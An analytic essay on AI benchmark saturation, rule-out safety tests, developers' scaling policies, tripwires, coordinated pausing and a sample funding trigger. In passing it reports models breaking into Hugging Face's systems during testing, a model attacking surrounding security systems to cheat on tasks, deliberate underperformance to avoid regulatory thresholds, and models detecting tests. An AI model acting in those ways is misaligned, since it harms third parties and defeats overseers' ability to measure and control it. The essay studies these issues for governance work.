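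Whether the gap is widening, as he also argues, depends on which success rate one uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly changed, rising from 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to only two points, the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, and OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents different work as they improved. But the calculation shows how Naam and the people he criticises can both be describing the same agents, which became much better at long tasks without becoming much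 more dependable on short ones.

A funder should therefore follow the 80% horizon for work that people leave unsupervised, and the 50% horizon for attackers, who can try again.

### Choosing a line on a smooth curve

An open-ended measure is very attractive as a trigger because it gives advance warning. A benchmark that every model fails until suddenly none do gives no such warning. In February 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about 12 hours, a funder could have decided to act at 40 hours, a working week. Reaching that level would take 1.7 doublings, or about five months at the doubling time METR had found since 2024 and eleven at the rate since 2019. Astra, which reportedly reached about a week on METR's new tasks, came out after seven months. A funder who needed a year to prepare would have seen in February that even the slower estimate left too little time, and that she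 should start at once.

Being able to forecast the value also helps. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a January 2026 forecast by its author, a METR staff member, who expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40 hours. A reading of one week, taken in the autumn, is therefore higher than she thought likely and should change a plan more than a reading of 24 hours would have. Part of the surprise may come from the change of tasks.

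Rates of change are harder to act on. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR attributed about 80% of the company's speed-up to AI, but Rodriguez gives the range of its estimate for the total speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, which spans the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* finds the acceleration convincing but concedes that someone looking only at released models could have seen a single step up and no lasting change of pace. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Rates also take time to measure. METR needed a year of models to estimate this one, and a funder who waits for a confirmed change will learn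 of it well after it began.

Thresholds such as 40 hours or a doubling of pace are arbitrary points on a smooth curve, so people can always argue for moving them a little further along. An AI completing a whole attack is hard to reinterpret, so a threshold is easier to defend if it corresponds to a task that matters. AISI's simulated network attack, for example, would take an expert about 20 hours, so a funder worried about hacking could set the threshold at 20 hours and plan to begin at 10.

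She would also need to say whose measurement counts and what to do when there isn't one. METR takes one to two weeks to test a model and does not test them all. In the summer of 2026, its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time horizon. A 20-hour threshold would also have failed that spring, because when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that nothing above 16 hours was reliable. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's attack.

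## What follows when safety tests saturate

The low scores that developers cite when they release a model are rule-out evidence, meaning evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. As Transformer summarised the reasoning, an AI that fails a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. A high score removes that evidence, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. When a test saturates, the field may need a harder one, but until it exists, the claim that the model lacks the ability needs other support.

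### A test that is necessary but not sufficient

Developers usually publish a system card with each model, describing how they tested it. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which a dangerous model should pass easily, from rule-in tests, which are harder and meant to show that a model has a dangerous ability. Most of the tests are rule-out tests, and Anthropic stresses that passing one does not show that a model is dangerous.

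One test concerned a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. The test consisted of research tasks, some of them scaled-down versions of the staff's own projects. A model that can't do most of these tasks can't do the job, so a low score is strong evidence that it is below the threshold. But the job also involves managing a week of loosely defined work and knowing what matters to the organisation, so a model that passes the test could still be below the threshold. Anthropic was confident that a score below 0.6 meant a model couldn't do the job. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612.

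Suppose, with invented numbers, that the funder thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being able to do the job. A model that can do the job would pass the test 98% of the time, and one that can't would pass 80% of the time, because most new models now pass. If the model fails, her estimate drops to about 2%. If it passes, her estimate rises only to 23%. A pass is very weak evidence of danger, but it doesn't give her the reassurance that a failure would have.

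This can affect her decision. If missing the danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should take precautions whenever her estimate is above 10%. She could have skipped them after a failed test, but not after a pass. This depends, however, on her estimate before the test. If she had started at 3%, a pass would raise it to less than 4%, and she would still have no reason to act.

Anthropic calls its research tests saturated, although a score of 0.61 probably leaves plenty of room for improvement. A test can therefore still be useful for ranking models when it no longer helps rule out danger.

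### Precautions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said the policy also required the stricter safeguards if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that threshold.

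Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, was far enough below the capability threshold for AI Safety Level 3 protections that it didn't need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The same evaluations could still rule out the need for these protections in Claude Sonnet 4, which is less capable than Opus 4.

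Anthropic had no better test ready, so it kept investigating and applied the safeguards in the meantime. It added classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data to make the model's files harder to steal. Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards after Sonnet 3.7 and said it might remove them if it found that Opus 4 did not need them.

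Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had not publicly defined that level. Without a public definition, outsiders can't check whether a model falls below it.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated the model as "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. High meant that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this.

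Some of OpenAI's tests could no longer rule out much capability. On a set of virology questions, every model it tested, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On a test of practical knowledge, all of them beat 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, though none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. The models still scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, which means OpenAI acted while at least one of its tests was still useful.

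OpenAI also relied on people's judgement. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its answers close to a specialist's, but found that it still made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI reasoned that recent improvements could together take a model over the threshold, even if each might look minor by itself. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise no single step might seem large enough to act on.

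The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. In a public post that Fortune (2025) quoted, Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he could not say for sure whether the model could help a novice, but that releasing it without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification on the same grounds.

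### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's automated safety tests had lost their use in three areas at once.

| Area | Tests that no longer ruled danger out | What Anthropic used instead | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Most of its research and engineering tasks | A survey of 16 staff and impressions of the model on long tasks | Published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model |
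| Biology | Most automated tests for ASL-4 | Trials with PhD-level biologists, and experts who probed the model for dangerous help | Kept ASL-3 safeguards |
| Hacking | All of its existing tests | Internal testing, which revealed abilities it had expected to see later | Gave priority to harder tests and closer monitoring |

In one engineering task, Opus 4.6 made a program 427 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. With the company's usual harness, the model made the program only 190 times as fast, so a better harness might have improved its results on other tasks too.

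Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.2 of 45 long tasks from SWE-bench Verified, just below one threshold for coding ability, which was 22.5. But OpenAI's audit had found faulty tests in most of the tasks that were difficult for o3. Unless Anthropic had removed all tasks with faulty tests, those tests may have kept the score below the threshold, and the result could give false reassurance.

For the decision about AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey. In it, 16 people judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

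METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic had told participants that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and it had questioned only those who gave worrying answers. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. METR added that AI could dramatically speed up research before it replaced every entry-level researcher, a possibility the survey did not address.

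METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

Later system cards relied partly on comparisons with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. The July card for Opus 5 compared it with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This method is quick, and reasonable if the earlier assessment was right, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to the new one. It also can't clear a model that is more capable than all its predecessors.

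### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

In July 2025, OpenAI's hacking tests could still show that a model was below the High threshold, as they did for ChatGPT agent, which performed about as well as o3. OpenAI had recently replaced its older exercises with harder ones, on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower. By February 2026, it had begun treating a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, again as a precaution. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each later launch.

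A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI based this judgment on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning whenever it worked as an agent. Axios reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

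On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, after an investigation described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the threshold, since a Critical model must also find flaws that nobody has told it about. OpenAI also suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

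OpenAI concluded that Astra had the ability only 25 days after the announcement that the company could not rule it out. Dismissing that announcement as a mere lack of proof would have been a mistake. No similar finding has confirmed that the biological precautions of 2025 were needed, and the laboratory trial with models from that year found no clear benefit for beginners. These cases are too few to establish how often a real danger soon follows when a developer can no longer rule one out.

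OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with restricted access to its advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the test results and an incident in July as reasons for the delay. In that incident, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

### Too few hard tests and too little time

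Building a harder test, the obvious response when a safety test saturates, is difficult. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, based on serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, buying 20 flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of writing any tasks. One developer suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws, which would mean letting the model probe real systems to find out whether it was dangerous.

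Some outside testers also reported that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests before the release. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the model's behaviour changed, apparently because OpenAI had altered it. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning and scored below o3 on some questions. A reader who did not know about the change might have found the low scores reassuring.

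Developers are also short of time. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find and fix bugs in the software used to test it, and warned that a misaligned model could exploit this arrangement. Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4.6 had done so.

Even an outside test with enough time may come too late if it happens just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful goals could do damage during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, since the models involved were still being tested. A developer therefore needs evidence that rules out such dangers before it gives a model powerful tools.

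### When judgement replaces measurement

Without good tests, companies rely on judgement to decide whether their own products are dangerous. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi complained that such decisions now rested on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". In the second part of his review, he agreed that Anthropic had been right to release the model under ASL-3, but doubted that its process would reliably reach the right decision about later models. He thought other companies' systems were worse.

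Judgement may be biased towards what the company wants. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, experts used the model to write a detailed laboratory plan, and graders counted the critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally said an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign. It later lowered the figure to 1.8, saying this better represented the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. Users of Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change did not affect the verdict. But a future model whose users average three errors would cross the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic may well be right about the science, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the change if someone else had made it.

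Anthropic has replied that expert judgement already played a large part in assessing other risks, and that studying how its own staff work with a model could be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision after considering all the evidence, and test scores never determined it automatically.

Anthropic's better answer was to make less depend on the judgement of whether Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. Reaching it would have required ASL-3 security and a written argument that Anthropic had limited the risk from a model pursuing harmful goals. The model already had that security, and Anthropic published the argument anyway, in a sabotage report. A mistaken survey would therefore have done less harm than the criticism suggests. But this approach works only when the stricter safeguards already exist.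 Anthropic expected the next threshold, AI R&D-5, to require much stronger safeguards, which it had not yet worked out in detail.

The objection is also stronger against some decisions than others. In May 2025, July 2025 and August 2026, companies used their judgement to add safeguards that their tests had not shown to be necessary. If they were wrong, they inconvenienced customers and spent money unnecessarily. With the staff survey, Anthropic used judgement to conclude that a model was below a threshold after the tests had stopped supporting that conclusion. That decision needs much better evidence, because a mistake could leave a danger without adequate safeguards.

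### Testing the safeguards instead

Early in 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Transformer that arguments that a model is safe because it cannot do dangerous things would fail within about a year. He was roughly right about AI research and hacking. Lawrence Chan, then at METR, expected developers to argue instead that a model could not do dangerous things while they watched it closely. They would then have to test their safeguards, for example by having people play a model trying to evade those safeguards.

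OpenAI ran tests of this kind on Astra. The model refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

These results are encouraging, but an attacker can keep trying after a refusal, and a test on which the model never misbehaves can detect little further improvement. A perfect result is also weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, which Chan says models are learning to do. Readers often can't tell which dangers a safety test leaves out, since Yu and colleagues found these gaps described for only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed.

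When a safety test saturates, the funder should pay for a harder one and support safeguards that developers can relax if they prove unnecessary. If a developer still claims that a model lacks the dangerous ability, she should ask what evidence now supports that claim. Saturation itself is only very weak evidence that harm is near.

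## Rules written before the results arrive

When an AI model passes a well-known test, sceptics often decide that the test was easier than it looked, while people who were already alarmed call the result decisive. The sceptics can usually point to a real flaw, such as leaked questions, practice on similar tasks or a harness that accounted for much of the score. If the model had failed, the alarmed could have said that the testers allowed too few tokens or that the answer key was wrong. Nearly every benchmark has some such fault, so people can explain away almost any result they dislike.

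They may also forget what they expected. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked people before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Afterwards, participants tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A funder who was surprised by a benchmark score in September may likewise believe by December that she had expected it.

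A precommitment is a decision about how to respond to a given result, fixed before anyone knows the result. For instance, ARC Prize had set its cost limit and target in advance, so it could rule on o3's score the same day.

Writing the decision down also exposes a common mistake in reasoning. In the first invented example, the funder put a 20% chance on dangerous capability being near and an 83% chance on the benchmark saturating. Saturation would raise her estimate to 23%, and its absence would lower it to 6%:

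0.83 × 23% + 0.17 × 6% ≈ 20%

The average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, has to equal her present estimate. If a pass would worry her more but a failure would not worry her any less, she has made an error. She is much more likely to notice it if she has to write down both answers beforehand.

### What preregistration has done for science

Scientists can also be tempted to choose their main outcome after seeing the results. If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The researchers can then present that outcome as the one they cared about all along. Preregistration is supposed to prevent this by having them publish their main outcome and planned analysis before they collect the data.

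Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers registered their trials in advance, only 2 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary treatment had also improved and left less room for a new drug to help.

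Psychology shows a similar contrast. Some journals accept a study based on its plan, before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of such studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for ideas they already doubt, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Registration works less well when nobody compares the plan with the published paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. In 58 of them, the trial researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

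A developer or funder who wants the same benefit therefore needs an outsider to keep a record of the rule and check whether it is followed. Developers are also more tempted to deviate than scientists are, because keeping their word may mean delaying a product.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how such rules could work for AI. An if-then commitment requires a developer to have certain safeguards in place once a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. He calls the capability a tripwire. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

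His main example is a model that can advise someone on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store its files where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not keep the model.

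People who disagree about timelines can sign the same commitment, because those who think the capability is near will expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to pay for little more than testing.

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes five criteria for choosing a tripwire:

- A plausible account exists of how the capability would lead to harm.
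- The necessary safeguards are hard to build. A developer can simply adopt easy ones straight away.
- The potential damage is very high, such as a real possibility of losses above $100 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
- The capability might appear fairly soon.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test anyone could run within about a year. For the weapons example, the model might guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. Cheaper tests should cover abilities a model would need to pass the limit eval, so that failing one is good evidence of safety. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test would remain to show that. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act, so the response is settled before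 the tests run out.

He is much less definite about who should judge. He mentions company boards and outside audits, and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by August 2024 all the company policies it had studied used capability thresholds and required stronger safeguards for models that approached them. The companies themselves wrote these rules, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results.

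*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that developers act as if they had written such rules in 2020. People might then have called for a pause if AI seemed to deceive its makers or pretended to share their values, and the post considers such conditions now met or nearly met. This is a useful reminder of how far people's standards have moved. But anyone who writes the conditions today already knows which ones have come true, and can choose them to fit, which precommitment was supposed to prevent.

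### Pausing together

A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that does not. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that developers stop together, in five steps:

1. Developers have their most advanced models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model turns out to have them, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers hear about it and pause related work too.
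4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it has met agreed safety thresholds.

Who judges the results depends on which of four versions of the rules is adopted. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or all hire the same auditor. Governments could also require the tests and pauses by law. A shared auditor would stop companies from judging their own results, but agreements between competitors to stop work may violate antitrust law. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* extends the idea to governments and argues that the most powerful signatories would have an interest in checking one another's compliance.

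If companies share a trigger, a faulty test result that would have stopped one of them for a month stops the whole industry for a month. A shared trigger should therefore require correspondingly stronger evidence than a single company's would.

### How Anthropic's promise fared

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

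Anthropic reviewed its compliance after a year and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic elicitation techniques, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the safety margin it had promised. It judged the added risk minimal. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. Publishing the lapses was good practice, and more than many of the researchers in the COMPare study had done.

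The policy had its clearest success in May 2025, when Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. But eight days before releasing the model, Anthropic had changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, a revision it called minor.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the policy's basic structure.

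| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | No halt if a competitor has already released a comparable or better model |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Required, but mostly still undefined | Recommended for the whole industry, apart from what Anthropic will do alone |
| Main source of pressure | Fixed requirements | Public goals that are not binding, and regular reports on risk |

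The condition about competitors comes from The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments of this kind. Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that early voluntary rules could include an escape clause, but his clause applied when a developer outside the rules was close to overtaking those who followed them.

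Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. After its models passed quick biology tests, it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high, and laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question for its newest models. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened the case for action.

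Anthropic also argued that it could not meet some of the highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND called the strictest level of security for model files "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

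Competition also mattered. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training. The word "implicitly" left some room for argument, but the later promise to pause was widely understood.

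Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything, and many now expected Anthropic to make an effort only where it did not interfere much with business. Zvi asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not keep its own.

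The critics have the better argument about trust. A promise is most useful when it becomes hard to keep, and other companies, employees and governments may have relied on this one. Ambiguous tests don't explain why Anthropic dropped the pause, because it had earlier responded to ambiguous results by adding safeguards and carrying on. Competition and the impossible requirements explain the decision much better. Still, the old rule would eventually have required one company to stop while its rivals continued, and Karnofsky had warned from the start that voluntary commitments would not hold back companies competing for large profits.

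### Slowing down without a fixed trigger

Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

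These measures were costly and probably useful, but outsiders could not have predicted them from the written policy and don't know how much progress would satisfy the company in January.

Anthropic did adopt one new fixed rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The dispute here is only about how long the pause should be. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that rapid self-improvement takes six more generations of models, in which case the pauses would add up to only 84 days. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, and therefore when the rule applies.

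In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold for hacking. Changing a rule while a result is coming in looks suspicious, but it can make the rule stricter. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, and the company still classified Astra as Critical two weeks later. Outsiders need to see both the old and new texts to know whether a revision has tightened or loosened a rule.

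The goals that replaced Anthropic's fixed requirements are easier to check. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to build, by January 2027, a method for finding ways around its biological safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the participants in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic made that assessment itself, and the goal did not depend on what its models could do.

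### Benchmarks in law

A law can bind every developer at once, which would remove Anthropic's main objection to acting alone. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to qualify if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, number of users, and "benchmarks and evaluations" of what it can do.

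The Annex names no particular benchmark and sets no score. This leaves developers unsure whether it covers their models, but it also means the law doesn't depend on a test that may become outdated. If the Commission had chosen ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, with a threshold of 50%, the rule might have taken effect only after the test had lost much of its value. The Commission can update benchmarks faster than a new law could be passed, but the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 60% in less than six months.

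Developers now try to score high on tests because high scores attract customers. A legal threshold that attached expensive duties to a high score would give them a reason to score low. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the Commission's own research centre, point to studies showing that people can make a model deliberately underperform. A regulator would need its own testers, with enough access to draw out the model's full ability.

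The best-known benchmarks also miss many of the dangers the law covers. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the risk categories of the Act's code of practice. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research alone. The researchers used only question sets and left out coding tests, so tests of these abilities may exist elsewhere. Still, saturation of all six benchmarks would give a regulator no direct evidence about loss of control.

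Lawmakers can instead require developers to publish their own rules, as California and New York have done. This avoids fixing a test in law but leaves the choice of test to the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require testing, audits and limits on speed, though he still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he has also suggested a checkpoint system. It would be an if-then commitment with the force of law, under which a model that reached a set capability threshold could go no further without evidence of specific safety properties.

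OpenAI also wants shared limits, and would measure them mainly by perplexity, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If the model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity needs no exam questions and improves smoothly, so it is unlikely to saturate as suddenly as a benchmark.

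OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have missed much of the advance in o3. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures because those figures come from its internal code.

### A trigger for a small funder

A small research funder can in some respects write a better rule than a legislature, because she needs nobody else's agreement and can replace the rule every year. Suppose she has an annual budget of $4 million and keeps $600,000 of it in reserve. She worries that AI will speed up AI research before anyone can monitor the systems doing that research.

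She chooses METR's version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to make a training program faster. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work buys a gain of roughly 4%, while the best model it tested gained about 1.5% on the same budget. Before signing, she asks METR whether any newer model has already passed her threshold. Everything else in the table is invented.

| Part of the rule | What she writes |
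|---|---|
| Measure | Gain in speed on a version of the program newer than the model's training data |
| Threshold | A median gain of at least 4% over three runs by a publicly available model |
| Budget and scaffold | $10,000 per run, with METR's basic harness and nothing written for this task; runs with cheating count as failures |
| Independent check | METR runs the test, and a second evaluator repeats it |
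| If nobody runs the test | She pays for a run if no result appears by 30 June 2027 |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 |
| Action | Grants for tools that monitor AI agents doing research |
| Size | $300,000 at once and $300,000 after the second evaluator confirms the result |
| Reversal | No second payment if the repeat shows a gain below 2%, or if an audit finds that the model had seen the solutions |

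The program must be newer than the model's training data because contestants publish their improvements, which the model could otherwise copy. If the repeat gives a gain between 2% and 4%, she holds the second payment and orders three more runs. The first three runs would cost up to $30,000, which even she can afford.

She also records that she gives a model a 75% chance of passing by the expiry date if dangerous capability is near, and a 25% chance if it is not. A pass would raise her estimate that dangerous capability is near from 20% to 43%. That is above her threshold for acting, which is 33% if she considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm. If no model passes, her estimate falls to about 8%, and she gives the reserve to a doctoral programme instead.

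The action is limited to 15% of her budget because the test is narrow. A computer measures the test result, whereas AI agents have done badly at deciding which experiments are worth running. A pass therefore doesn't justify closing her long-term programmes, and the rule doesn't affect them. She accepts only projects that can finish in 18 months because the monitoring tools must be ready within her expected lead time.

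### When the test turns out to be bad

A fixed rule can bind people to a bad test. A promise to act at 90% on the uncorrected FrontierMath would probably have done so. A rule can also lead people to ignore better evidence. If the speedrun stayed below 4% while agents were visibly running a laboratory, the funder would be foolish to wait for her threshold.

She can allow revisions, but only before results arrive. She might review the rule every January and July, publish each change with her reasons, and apply it only to models released at least 90 days later. She can also write down what would void the test, such as an audit that finds a serious fault, and who would then decide. She could then still replace a bad measure, but it would be hard to move the threshold just because she dislikes a score.

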